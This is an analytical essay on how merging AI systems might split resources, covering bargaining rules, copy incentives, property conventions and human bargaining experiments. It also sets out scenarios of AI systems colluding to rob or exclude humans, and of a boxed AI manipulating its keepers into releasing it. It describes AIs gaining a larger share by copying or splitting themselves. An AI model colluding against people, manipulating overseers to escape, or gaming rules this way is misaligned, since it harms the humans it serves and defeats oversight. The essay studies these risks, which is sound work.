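A gets a smaller share than B under the first three rules because a small share already satisfies much of A's goal. If A were even easier to satisfy, with a utility of x raised to the power 0.1, Nash would give A about 9% and Kalai-Smorodinsky about 16.5%. A therefore has a reason to hide how easily it is satisfied. If B believed that A's utility was linear, both rules would give A half.

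Splitting the resource equally avoids comparing utilities, but only when there is one resource to split. Suppose there are 100 units of metal and 100 of energy. A values each unit of metal at 3 and each unit of energy at 1, and B the reverse. Half of each resource gives both sides a utility of 200. If A takes all the metal and B all the energy, both get 300, so splitting everything equally leaves each side with a third less than it could have had.

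### Can a formula fix the scale?

Some writers would keep the equal-weight sum and use a formula to set the units. Range normalisation sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Both utilities in the example already run from 0 to 1, so A still gets 25%. Variance normalisation rescales the functions so that they have the same variance across the possible outcomes. If every division in the example is equally likely, A's function varies less than B's, so rescaling raises A's weight to 0.55 and its share to 37.5%.

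Oesterheld thinks that range normalisation is a poor basis for compromise because it can leave a party worse off than having no deal. If a beggar and a millionaire gave their preferences equal weight, the millionaire would spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get little back. The method can also favour one of two equally powerful agents. Suppose one cares mostly about an outcome that is rarely attainable, while the other rates every outcome as simply good or bad. An ordinary decision might move the second agent's utility from 0 to 1 but would barely change the first's. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would therefore nearly always serve the second agent.

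Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, extends this objection to variance normalisation. In his counterexample, two players each get 0 if they pursue only their own goals. Player 1 could give up 1 unit of utility so that player 2 gains 3. Their utility functions have the same variance, so normalising doesn't change their relative scale, and the transfer still increases the sum. But player 1 would refuse it. The counterexample is weaker than it seems, because no available outcome gives player 1 more than 0, so no deal could benefit both players.

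The objection still holds where a deal would benefit both sides. Suppose A could secure 30% of the resource by fighting and B could secure 50%, with the other 20% lost. Both would gain from any division that gave A between 30% and 50%. Range normalisation takes no account of fighting and still gives A 25%, which A would reject. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky both start from the disagreement payoffs and give A just under 40%. With this narrower range of acceptable deals, the two rules differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, compared with about five points when disagreement left both sides with nothing.

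Oesterheld wants everyone to maximise the same impartially weighted sum. If each agent favoured its own goals, it would sometimes take a benefit for itself when the other could have gained slightly more, and over many such choices both would lose. A merger meets this condition automatically, since only one system remains to maximise the sum. He suggests setting the weights so that everyone gains equally from the compromise. Comparing gains also requires a common unit, but a mistake about the unit does less harm here, because every party still does better than it would with no deal.

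What counts as equal can also change as the parties learn more. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will share control of a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake, and they don't yet know which. Agent 1 gets 2 units of utility from a portion of strawberry and 1 from a portion of vanilla, and agent 2 the reverse. Each can send itself one portion or send the other 1.2 portions. Before they know the flavour, their positions are symmetric and equal weights seem fair. Under those weights, all the cake goes to agent 1 if it is strawberry and to agent 2 if it is vanilla. If the flavours are equally likely, each agent's expected utility is 2.2, compared with 1.5 if each served itself.

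Once the agents learn that the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 gets nothing and would want different weights. Under new weights that counted a portion of vanilla as equally valuable to both, each agent would send its 1.2 portions to the other. But agents who expected this revision would expect only 1.8 units before learning what the machine makes. Two merging systems would do better to fix the weights before either knows whose goal will be easier to serve.

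### Which rule would unfamiliar minds find?

A rule could serve as a focal point between very different minds if each would arrive at it independently. An essay on a decision-theory forum uses the made-up word "chaa" for such a point. It means a mathematically distinguished way to avoid destructive conflict, neutral enough that aliens would probably find it too. The essayist avoided "fair" because it brings in human intuitions, such as giving more to whoever cares more. A chaa outcome depends instead on how each side's options compare with what it would get without a deal.

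The essay requires a chaa outcome to meet three of Nash's four conditions: efficiency, symmetry and independence from the scale of each party's utility. An equal-weight sum fails the scale condition. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions meet all three, so choosing between them requires a further, much less obvious principle.

Nash's remaining condition is that removing unchosen options does not change the result. The essayist calls this baffling, because a party could lose every option that strongly favours it and be no worse off, although such options look like useful bargaining chips. If A can no longer receive more than 40% of the resource in the worked example, Nash's solution still gives it 33%. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, A's share falls from 38% to 23%, because its greatest possible gain has shrunk. A commenter defended Nash's condition, saying it makes the result less sensitive to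 how someone draws up the list of options. That defence has some force here, since two AIs might well list their options differently.

Kalai-Smorodinsky relies on the principle that a party whose options improve should not end up with less. The essayist found this appealing too, but less so on reflection. Utility numbers have no fixed unit, so raising those at the top of a party's scale may only mean that its utility function has changed shape. The essay doesn't settle on either rule as the focal point for bargaining.

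Treutlein favours Nash as a possible Schelling point. His agents, like Oesterheld's, cannot communicate, so a compromise works only if they independently think of the same one. He expects them to prefer a simple rule, and maximising a product of gains is simple. Nash also has more support from models of offers and counter-offers, such as Rubinstein's. His Google Scholar searches consistently turned up over ten times as many papers on Nash as on Kalai-Smorodinsky, though he concedes that Nash's fame and head start may explain some of that. A count of human papers is weak evidence about what aliens would choose, but it is better evidence about AI systems trained on human text, which would have learned from the same papers.

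Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, proposes another alternative, because he thinks that comparing utilities in the abstract neglects power. He imagines a galactic republic negotiating with a slug that owns at most one leaf. If they normalised their utilities and added them, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production would go to the slug. Armstrong instead sets each party's utility at 0 without a deal and at 1 with full control over the other's decisions, then maximises the sum. This multiplies the republic's utility by an enormous factor, because the republic could gain only a leaf, and shrinks the slug's utility to almost nothing, because the slug could gain a galaxy.

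In the worked example, Armstrong's rule gives A 25%, the same as equal weights do. He defends maximising a sum by pointing to parties that don't know which side of a bargain they will be on. If A and B were equally likely to be in either position, each would expect a utility of 0.625 under his rule and 0.618 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

Dai objected in the comments with an example in which Alice owns 51 units of a resource, Carol owns 49, and both have linear utilities. Alice could gain at most 49 units from Carol, and Carol could gain at most 51 from Alice. Alice's utility function therefore gets the larger multiplier, and all 100 units go to her. Another commenter noticed that Alice would then turn down a gift that gave her 1 unit and Carol 5, because Carol would become richer than Alice and get everything.

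Armstrong accepted that any rule that maximises a sum picks a point at one end of a straight frontier, but replied that he was assuming maximum ignorance about whom one might meet, so the chances of gaining and losing balance out. Two systems negotiating a merger would know a lot about each other, and the one that expected to lose would refuse. Treutlein rejects the rule for the related reason that it doesn't guarantee that everyone gains.

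### Borrowing a unit from money

People often measure both sides' gains in dollars to avoid comparing utilities. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob splitting 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions both give them 50 tokens apiece, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If Bob can pay Alice, they do better by having him exchange all the tokens for $1 billion and splitting the money equally.

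A commenter objected that this ignores Bob's far better exchange rate. The post's author answered that neither party could get the billion without the other's agreement, and that Bob got his rate by luck. The author added that if Bob had paid for it, he should recover his costs before they split the rest.

The CoCo value, short for cooperation and competition, extends this approach to any two-player game in which the players can pay each other. The chaa essay illustrates it with two hot dog sellers. Alice sells twice as well as Bob, the beach has twice as many customers as the airport, and each earns half as much if they sell in the same place. Together they earn the most, $250, if Alice takes the beach and Bob takes the airport. The cooperative part of the calculation credits each with half, $125.

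In the competitive part, each tries to out-earn the other by as much as possible. Both would go to the beach, where Alice would earn $100 and Bob $50. The CoCo value adds half the difference, $25, to Alice's $125 and subtracts it from Bob's, so Alice ends with $150 and Bob with $100. In practice, she takes the beach, he takes the airport, and she pays him $50. The calculation applies the same rules to both players, but Alice gets more because she would earn more if they competed for customers.

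Both methods need a currency that each side values in direct proportion to its amount. A merger may divide everything the parties own, leaving no outside money to pay with, and the resource itself won't work because A has square-root utility. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests that agents could pay each other in merger weights, as the parties to Critch's bets do. But a change in weight from 0.50 to 0.51 is worth half the resource or more to a linear goal and only 1% of the resource to a logarithmic one, so weights aren't a common unit either.

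### Who counts as a party?

All the rules so far assume that each goal has one representative. But anyone with enough hardware can copy an AI system, so the number of representatives is partly a choice. If A runs as nine copies and B as one, an equal split per copy gives A's goal 90% of the resource, while an equal split per goal still gives it 50%.

Counting developers gives a different result when one developer has built systems with different goals. Suppose B's developer also runs a system C, whose goal differs from both A's and B's.

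| Systems present | A's goal, split per copy | A's goal, split per goal | A's goal, split per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A, one B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nine As, one B | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| One A, one B, one C | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Nine As, one B, one C | 82% | 33% | 50% |

If both sides respond to the incentive to copy, they can waste much of what they are dividing. Suppose that each copy uses up 1% of the total. A side with n copies facing m copies then ends up with a fraction n/(n + m) − n/100 of the total. Once both sides have 25 copies, neither can do better by changing its number. They still split the total equally, as they would have with one copy each, but copying has used up half of it.

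Copying A increases its share under some bargaining formulas but not others. If the Nash product includes a separate factor for each copy of A, having two copies raises A's share in the square-root example from 33% to 50%, and having ten raises it to 83%. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, A's share stays at 38% because the rule gives each side the same fraction of its greatest possible gain, and that fraction doesn't change when copies with the same utility are added.

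Treutlein counts it against Kalai-Smorodinsky that a goal gets no larger share when more players hold it. In his example, three players share a surplus and two of them have the same goal. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives that goal half of the surplus, whereas two players with different goals would have received a third each. Nash gives the shared goal two thirds. His judgement is reasonable for distant civilisations that did not multiply in order to win a negotiation. Between AI systems, however, Nash would reward making copies, because each extra copy would increase its goal's share.

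Giving each distinct goal an equal share removes the reward for making exact copies of a system, but it rewards making near copies. B's developer could train a system whose goal differs trivially from B's and claim another share. Someone would have to decide how different two goals must be to count separately. Giving each developer an equal share instead closes that loophole, but a company could divide itself into two to get a second share.

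A related problem affects the Shapley value, a rule for dividing joint earnings. It pays each contributor the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could join. If a factory needs one owner and one worker, each gets half of the profit. If the owner splits into a financier and a technologist, and the factory needs the consent of both as well as the worker, each of the three gets a third, so the owner's side gets two thirds. An AI could try to increase its share in the same way, by dividing itself into parts that must all approve the merger.

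The same difficulty comes up in discussions of voting. *Ideas wanted* asks what would happen to the principle of one person, one vote in a world of "ems", human minds running as software that anyone could copy as needed. A participant in another forum discussion suggested that a person and all their copies should share a single vote. Someone asked in reply what should happen when the copies live different lives and diverge.

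Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence", and name mass production as one possible source of such claims. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* adds that digital minds could greatly outnumber people, because developers could create them much faster, and could be far better at turning resources into well-being. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that human norms will not always suit minds so different from ours.

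The number of digital minds could matter a great deal to what a society might owe them, but a merger combines goals. A thousand copies of a paperclip maker want the same paperclips as one copy does, so counting them separately doesn't change what is wanted. Extra copies might make A stronger in a fight, but the disagreement payoffs already reflect that strength. If a rule starts from those payoffs and also counts the copies as parties, it credits A for them twice.

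Oesterheld suggests making each value system's gains proportional to the resources it invests. Copying then brings no advantage unless the copies add resources of their own, and a widely shared goal still gets credit for everything its holders contribute. But a value system that contributed 80% of the resources would receive 80% of the gains, which is not an equal split. The parties would also need to agree on who owned which resources before the merger.

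## Could existing laws and property claims serve as the dividing rule?

If two merging systems can agree on who owned what beforehand, they may not need a new dividing rule. The successor could use each party's former assets for that party's goals. Current possession is about as easy to recognise as an equal split, but it usually gives a different division. Respecting it might limit what strong systems take from each other. It might also protect people and weaker systems outside the deal, but that requires a separate argument.

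### How possession settles a contest

The Hawk-Dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology, shows how possession can settle a dispute between rivals who don't care about ownership itself. Two equally strong animals want a territory worth 100. A Hawk always fights. A Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. The winner of a fight gets the territory and the loser gets an injury worth −200, so two Hawks average −50 each. An animal using a third strategy fights if it is the owner, meaning it arrived first, and yields if it arrived second. The table shows an animal's average payoff if it is the owner in half of its contests.

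| Strategy | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against "owner fights, intruder yields" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −50 | 100 | 25 |
| Dove | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Owner fights, intruder yields | −25 | 75 | 50 |

When everyone else follows the third strategy, a newcomer does best to follow it too. A Hawk would keep fighting owners, and a Dove would share land that it could have kept. Two players who respect possession never fight. But the opposite rule, under which the intruder fights and the owner yields, also gives an average of 50 and is just as stable. Since the payoffs are the same, possession needs some other advantage, such as being the rule that everyone notices.

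The rule also fails when an intruder would win more than two-thirds of the time, because the intruder then does better to fight even an owner who is sure to resist. Between equals, it fails if the territory is worth more than the harm from losing a fight. In the earlier example, where war would destroy 20 of 100 units, A could expect 48 units from fighting and B 32, so B would not give up everything just because A got there first. Possession could settle that dispute only if A already held between 48 and 68 units. If A held only 30, it would attack because it could expect more from fighting.

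### Property without courts

In *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), the economist David Friedman gave a similar explanation of why people respect property claims that no court enforces and that they may not think just. Suppose two farmers live without a government, and a stream runs between their farms. If they are about equally able to attack and defend, Friedman expects them to accept the stream as the boundary. If one is slightly stronger and demands a small tribute, the other can credibly refuse. Paying might be less harmful than fighting this time, but it would give up the only line both farmers recognise, and nothing would naturally limit the next demand.

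In *A Positive Account of Rights*, Friedman describes a neighbour who threatens to dump his trash over your fence every week unless you pay him $5. Clearing it up would cost you $10 or $20, and going to the authorities would cost more. Friedman predicts that you would refuse and go to the authorities anyway. He compares this to the behaviour of territorial animals, which attack a trespasser more fiercely the farther it comes into their territory. The trespasser usually retreats unless it is much stronger.

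The same essay gives a case where an equal split has the advantage. Friedman expects two bank robbers to divide their loot evenly, even though each thinks he did more than half the work, because the alternative is to keep arguing until the police arrive. Unlike the farmers, who already had farms, neither robber had an earlier claim to the money.

Merging systems would probably face both situations at once. They would already control some computers and power plants, while nobody would hold most of the matter and energy beyond Earth. Suppose A holds 20 units, B holds 5, and the other 75 are unclaimed. If each keeps what it has and they split the rest equally, A gets 57.5. An equal split of everything gives A 50, and a division in proportion to current holdings gives it 80. With the war odds used earlier, B would accept either of the first two divisions but not the third. A would naturally describe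 the negotiation as one about property, and B as one about sharing a windfall. Friedman thinks much of bargaining consists of such attempts to change how the other side sees the choices.

Two of his remarks count against relying on this with AI. The first is that people can coordinate on a number that seems special only because they classify numbers in a few ways. To a sufficiently capable mind every number would be special, so none would stand out. The second is that he expects violent conflict to be especially likely where cultures meet, because each side may see different dividing lines. Two AI systems built by different companies might or might not share a training culture.

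Friedman's account mostly concerns parties who can hurt each other, and his discussion of whaling shows what happens to everything else. Nineteenth-century captains followed efficient rules for deciding who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another brought in, because any two captains gained by agreeing on a rule. A limit on the total catch would have helped only if nearly everyone kept to it. No such limit arose, and the captains hunted one species after another almost to extinction.

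### Hanson's case for a shared law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks law could protect people even after they lose the power to defend a boundary. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he argues that people choosing a country to retire in would care much less about how its inhabitants answered a survey on values than about whether the inhabitants would rob them. Once AI systems far surpass people, people will be like retirees, with few skills to sell. If the systems keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property, Hanson expects people's savings to buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world. He adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings and secure property rights could ensure many surviving descendants.

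Many readers wondered why the systems wouldn't kill everyone and take their property. Hanson answered in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* that the rest of society could already do this to retirees, but doesn't. Organising the theft would be difficult, and success would make another theft easier to organise, so everyone who took part would have more reason to fear being the next victim. If the intended victims were well integrated into society, they would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest robbing someone else.

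Suppose ten equally strong AI systems could rob people without loss and split the proceeds equally. The fear of being robbed next would deter them only if the theft raised each system's risk of later losing everything by at least people's share of the total. If people held 1 unit and the systems held 9.9 each, theft would leave each system with 10 units, and a 1% added risk would be enough to cancel the gain. If people held 50 units and the systems held 5 each, theft would double each system's holdings, and it would take a 50% added risk to cancel the gain. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger for protecting a modest retirement income than for protecting half the universe.

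The forum post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* extends the argument by treating law as a pact in which a very large group promises to side with whoever is being dominated. Powerless people could still be safe if enough strong members upheld the pact and found it hard to organise against it. Three systems that together had as much power as everyone else could organise against it more easily than millions could. The post also concedes that some of the restraint people now show towards the weak may come from compassion, which AI systems might lack.

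The post's main worry is that an obvious line between people and AI could become a focal point. Every system may expect the others to be on the AI side, so a conspiracy would need little organising. Robbing people would also look like a special case, so each system would have less reason to fear being robbed next, and the 1% risk in the example might shrink to almost nothing. The post recommends blurring the line with trade, friendship, and many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, and warns against separate laws for the two groups.

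Hanson similarly wants AI systems to be well integrated into society and to gain power gradually and peacefully, obeying the law at each step. One reader was unconvinced by the comparison with retirees and pointed out that attempts to exterminate whole groups have been common in the past 200 years.

### Dai's reply and the colonial comparison

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai quoted Hanson's retirement passage to reject it. If AIs that can merge need no laws among themselves, they don't need the law that protects people either, so efforts to preserve today's legal institutions would probably be futile. In the ten-system example, the merged AI would have no other system to fear, so people's last unit would be worth taking.

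Hanson replied elsewhere that he found it implausible on its face that AI would be vastly better at coordination. He had also noted that agents whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly. Dai thought that most real coordination costs come from differences in values. In the discussion of his own post, Dai also said that enforcing deals is usually a bigger problem than bargaining over them. In large companies, for example, nobody can enforce an agreement to stop shirking and office politics.

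Even if Dai is right about the effects of merging, his reply depends on how many systems merge. If two large blocs remain, they still need a way to keep the peace, and law might take fewer resources than a permanent arms race. The parties to a merger also need a dividing rule before they hand anything over. They could set their terms by existing property claims, build a successor that honours those terms exactly, and still leave people with nothing. Only a party that cared about human claims, or feared someone who did, would have reason to write them into the successor.

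A commenter in the same discussion saw a close parallel in European colonization. European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. The commenter imagined a Native American prophet with Hanson's views, who advises his tribe to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the laws Europeans use with each other. That advice would have been disastrous. AI systems might likewise compete furiously, and even fight, but still find a way to exclude people from any deal they reached.

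The comparison fits the partition of Africa in the late nineteenth century better than it fits the Americas, where Britain, France and Spain fought repeated wars over territory. It does show that a convention can restrain how strong parties treat each other while doing little for anyone else. But it doesn't directly test Hanson's proposal. Europeans arrived with their own laws and a clear idea of who was outside them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns against that situation. AI systems, by contrast, would start out inside human institutions, and people would start out owning nearly everything.

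### Claims with nothing behind them

Some people look to decision theory for protection instead. An agent that follows logical decision theory takes into account that others may predict its reasoning and act on the prediction. Two such agents can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each would otherwise gain by betraying the other. Some have concluded that a superintelligent paperclip maker that follows this theory would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies.

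Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks this misreads the theory. Agents that follow it cooperate when it gets them more of what they want. They defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's behaviour doesn't depend on theirs. To get a share, people would have to make some choice that depended on whether the AI would give them one.

Soares imagines people who have locked a paperclip-making AI in a box and will release it in return for half the universe. They can't fully understand its code, so they guess there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than waiting for the next AI. But they would also release an AI that looked the same and planned to break its word, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that kept the deal. For the deal to work, they would need to understand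 the AI well enough to tell whether it would keep its word. Soares argues that people who could do that could probably build an AI that wanted to help them. He also doubts that they would get as far as negotiating, because he expects the AI to manipulate them into letting it out.

A property deed is much like the rock if an AI can ignore it without consequence. Hanson can accept this because, in his argument, the threat of consequences comes from other AI systems that need the law for themselves. Soares's argument applies most strongly to a world with one dominant system, or with several that have merged.

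In the most direct reply to Soares, one critic agreed that decision theory wouldn't get people half the universe, but thought his argument didn't rule out a share between a millionth and a trillionth. Soares had answered that an AI could still make a lot of paperclips from a single star system, and that a superintelligence could become almost certain that people had been unable to check its intentions. He allowed that an AI might save scans of human brains to sell to any aliens it later met, but he counted this as charity from the aliens rather than a result of human bargaining. The critic also warned that an AI willing to spare people a tiny share might still kill huge numbers of them while taking control.

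Others suggested a kind of insurance. People might build a friendly AI in some branches of history, and it could give some resources to a paperclip maker's goals if paperclip makers in other branches spared the people there. Soares expected such a trade to lose more than it gained, partly because the friendly AI would have to deal with so many possible goals. A commenter disagreed about the benefits, saying they would gladly take a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including themselves and their loved ones, over a 1% chance of everything. For someone who values additional resources so much less once they have that utopia, even a trade that gave up a lot could be worthwhile. The trade would still require an AI that could verify what was happening in another branch.

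### If coordination improves slowly

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, objects to the assumption that people will face perfectly coordinated systems. The ability to coordinate comes in degrees, today's systems cannot merge, and he expects their coordination to improve gradually. He thinks people will probably hand over control while AI systems still coordinate only modestly better than people do. At that point, even the powerful would usually lose less by working within a legal system than by fighting. A group that coordinated unusually well could exist within that system without overthrowing it, as many do now.

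An opponent replied that slow progress could still end with AI systems acting as a single agent. Barnett answered that people would see power concentrating and could pull back before the harm became extreme. This answer seems less certain than his claim about gradual progress, because competing companies and governments may not agree to stop a trend even if people notice it.

Under his argument, people have some leverage when they negotiate the handover, which Soares's prisoner-keepers lacked, but they may not be able to keep what they negotiate once that leverage is gone. Suppose people secure 20 of the 100 units at the handover, and ten equally strong systems later become able to take those units without spending any of their own. By the earlier calculation, each system would prefer to leave people's property alone only if it saw at least a 20% risk of losing everything by taking it. Ten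 rivals that depended on the same law might see a risk that large, but a successor that had absorbed all ten would have no rival to fear.

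## What do people do when fairness and bargaining power point to different divisions?

Economists have paid people to bargain in laboratories, and when neither side has an advantage, the results hardly vary. In Nydegger and Owen's *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974), pairs asked to divide a dollar split it equally. They still did so when one player could receive no more than 60 cents, although the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given that player only 37.5 cents.

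*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports an experiment with 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, and the experimenters paid real money for the eggs. Partners were anonymous, changed every round, and could exchange offers and messages throughout. In the one round that put both players in the same position, 86% of the Paris pairs and 93% of the Tokyo pairs divided the hens equally.

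### Equal shares of what?

The economist Alvin Roth and several co-authors had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets instead of money. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. Suppose one player's prize is $20 and the other's is $5. If they split the tickets equally, their average winnings are $10 and $2.50. To make their average winnings equal, the player with the $5 prize needs 80 tickets.

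In *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) varied what players knew about each other's prizes when they bargained over lottery tickets. Players who knew only their own prizes tended to split the tickets equally, while players who knew both prizes moved towards equal expected money. Under Nash's theory, this information should have made no difference, because the Nash bargaining solution ignores the scale of each player's utility and gives each player half the tickets in both cases.

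Navarro and Veszteg also found that bargainers tended towards equal money. In one round, two farmers divided 150 hens, and one farmer's hens laid twice as many eggs as the other's. Dividing the hens equally would have earned the farmers 150 and 75, in euro cents or yen, but they could earn 100 each if the farmer with the poorer hens took 100. Across the experiment, farmers with better hens tended to accept fewer of them, and both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions predicted the deals poorly.

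Money gave these players a common unit, but two merging systems have none for comparing how well each achieves its goals. They are therefore more like Roth's players who knew only their own prizes. If this analogy holds, the human evidence favours an equal split of resources over an equal split of satisfaction, provided there is one main resource to divide.

### When one side could do better alone

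Equal splits are easy to explain when neither side has an advantage, but cases where one side has a good alternative to a deal are harder. The split-the-difference rule gives that side more than half whenever its alternative is better than the other side's, while the deal-me-out rule does so only if the alternative is worth more than half.

Binmore and colleagues' results favoured deal-me-out, but their players bargained under a fixed procedure that closely matched the theory behind that rule. Navarro and Veszteg let people bargain as they liked, and deal-me-out still came closest to the deals on average. But the most common deal was equal earnings, and some players accepted it even though they would have earned more by refusing.

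In five of the twelve rounds, equal earnings would have left the stronger player worse off than with no deal. The amounts below follow from the hens, egg rates and taxes that the experimenters set.

| Round | Stronger player's earnings without a deal | Each player's earnings if equal | Cost of equality to the stronger player | Deals in which neither player did worse than no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
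| 3 | 120 | 100 | 17% | 47% |
| 4 | 180 | 100 | 44% | 48% |
| 7 | 180 | 100 | 44% | 63% |
| 8 | 180 | 69 | 62% | 82% |
| 11 | 90 | 75 | 17% | 79% |

In round 4, more than half the deals left at least one player worse off than walking away would have. In that round, 62% of the Tokyo deals left neither player worse off, compared with only 33% of the Paris deals.

Navarro and Veszteg noticed that equal earnings became rare when the stronger player would have had to give up 62% or more of what that player could get without a deal. They suggest that people will give up earnings for equality only up to a point. But every session used the same order of rounds, so the players were also more experienced by round 8. Equality required giving up the same amount in rounds 4 and 7, yet fewer deals in round 7 left a player worse off than having no deal. In round 11 equality again required giving up little,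 and deals that left a player worse off remained uncommon. At least some of the change may have come from players learning to use their alternatives to a deal.

About 14% of pairs reached no deal. In 64% of these failures, the weaker player refused to earn less than the stronger one, even when the offer was better than no deal. Insisting on equal earnings could therefore cost both players money when the stronger one would not agree.

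Players in the stronger position gave up the most in face-to-face experiments. In *The Coase Theorem* (1982), Hoffman and Spitzer gave one player in each pair a fallback worth roughly 80% of the total if they made no deal, and many pairs still split the money equally. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, point out that those players sat together and had to sign a joint record of their agreement. Hoffman and Spitzer later had players win the stronger position in a game of skill and told them that using it was acceptable. The stronger players still averaged less than they could have had without a deal.

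Deal-me-out also did well where nothing enforced the agreement. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016) gives the example of a hospital that considers paying for a doctor's training, although a rival hospital might then hire the doctor away. The paper assumes that people keep their promises, but that resisting the temptation to break them takes effort. Of the four rules it tested, the clear winner was a form of deal-me-out that predicts equal payoffs unless one side's alternative or temptation makes such a deal unattractive. Two AI systems that could not bind each other might face similar temptations, but something would have to make them keep their promises, as these models assume people do.

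### How much of their power people use

Anbarci and Feltovich measured how strongly people respond to bargaining power across a range of positions. Under split-the-difference, a player's share rises by half a unit when their own disagreement payoff rises by one unit, and falls by half a unit when the other player's does. They added the sizes of these two effects into a single score. A player who follows split-the-difference scores 1, and a player who always takes half scores 0.

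In their 2013 study, Anbarci and Feltovich varied the disagreement payoffs at random between 5% and 45% of the total. The score was about 0.4 when players made one simultaneous claim each and about 0.6 when they could trade offers. Anbarci and Feltovich also reviewed other experiments, in which responses were 45% to 88% as large as theory predicted.

All the disagreement payoffs in the 2013 study were less than half of the amount being divided, so both players could always gain from an equal split. Anbarci and Feltovich removed that possibility in some rounds of a study published in 2018, with 176 people recruited at the University of Aberdeen. In each round, participants spent five minutes replacing letters with numbers, and each completed word added £0.15 to their disagreement payoff. Half of the participants received shorter words, so they usually completed more. In alternate rounds, pairs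 then bargained over £10.

In one version of the game, each player submitted a single claim without seeing the other's. If the claims totalled £10 or less, both players received what they had claimed. Otherwise, they got their disagreement payoffs. In the other version, players had two minutes to exchange offers but could not send messages. In 105 of the 440 pairs (24%), one player had earned a disagreement payoff above £5 and so would have earned less from an equal split than from disagreeing.

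The scores for pairs that reached a deal depended on both the procedure and the size of the disagreement payoff.

| Procedure | Neither disagreement payoff above half | One disagreement payoff above half |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous claim each | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Two minutes of offers | 0.68 | 0.87 |

People used their bargaining power least when an equal split was acceptable to both players and each had to guess the other's claim. Equal splits then made up 54% of deals, compared with 42% when players could exchange offers. When one player could get more than half without a deal, those shares fell to 5% and 8%.

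The highest score, 0.87, was not significantly different from a full response of 1. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 1.02, so people may still have been using only about three-quarters of their bargaining power. When offers were allowed, the rise from 0.68 to 0.87 was statistically significant among pairs that reached a deal. The rise was smaller and no longer significant when Anbarci and Feltovich included the pairs that failed to agree.

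The scores also help compare deal-me-out with split-the-difference. Deal-me-out gives each player half when neither could get more than that alone, so it predicts a score of 0 in the left column. When one player's disagreement payoff exceeds half, it gives that player exactly that payoff, so it predicts a score of 1 in the right column. Split-the-difference predicts 1 in both columns, so only the left column can be used to distinguish the two rules. Simultaneous claims come closer to deal-me-out's pattern, while open bargaining with small disagreement payoffs falls between the two.

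In the earlier example, A could expect 48 units from war and B 32, and split-the-difference gave them 58 and 42. If two systems started from an equal split and responded to their war payoffs as weakly as people making simultaneous claims (a score of 0.25), they would divide the resources 52-48. If they responded as strongly as people in open bargaining (0.68), the division would be about 55-45.

The experimenters had expected people to use their power more readily if they had earned it. The low score for simultaneous claims suggests that earning it made little difference, although this study did not test that directly. In *Is Earned Bargaining Power More Fully Exploited?* (2017), Feltovich compared earned and randomly assigned disagreement payoffs and found that people responded slightly more to the earned ones.

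Anbarci and Feltovich also suspected that how the bargain was described mattered. They predicted that if the experimenters gave players their disagreement payoffs first and let them bargain over the rest, most pairs would split the remainder equally. The game would be almost the same in money terms, but the division would respond fully to bargaining power. If their untested prediction is right, A could gain eight units in the example by persuading B to treat the 48 and 32 as settled before they discussed fairness. People seem to favor an even split of whatever they think is being divided, so a stronger party has a reason to argue about what that includes.

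### The price of an equal deal

Experiments with a fixed total cannot show whether people would give up joint earnings to keep things equal. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) tested this in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* with 112 people at the University of East Anglia. Pairs had two minutes to chat and agree on one of two or three contracts, each of which specified a payment for each player, and neither player earned anything if they failed to agree. Each person played 22 of these games, three of which counted for payment at £1 per 20 points.

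In one set of games, an unequal contract paid one player 40 points and the other 120. Some games also included the reverse contract, so either player could be favoured. The experimenters lowered the equal payment step by step.

| Equal payment to each player | Pairs choosing equality, either player could be favoured | Pairs choosing equality, only one player could be favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 95% | 93% |
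| 70 | 83% | 91% |
| 60 | 79% | 64% |
| 50 | 46% | 32% |
| 40 | 4% | 5% |
| 30 | 7% | 0% |

When an equal contract paid each player 80 points, it produced as much in total as an unequal contract, and nearly everyone chose it. When it paid 50 each, the pair earned 60 points less in total than under the unequal contract, and fewer than half chose it. When it paid 40 each, the less favoured player lost nothing by accepting the unequal contract, and almost no one chose the equal one.

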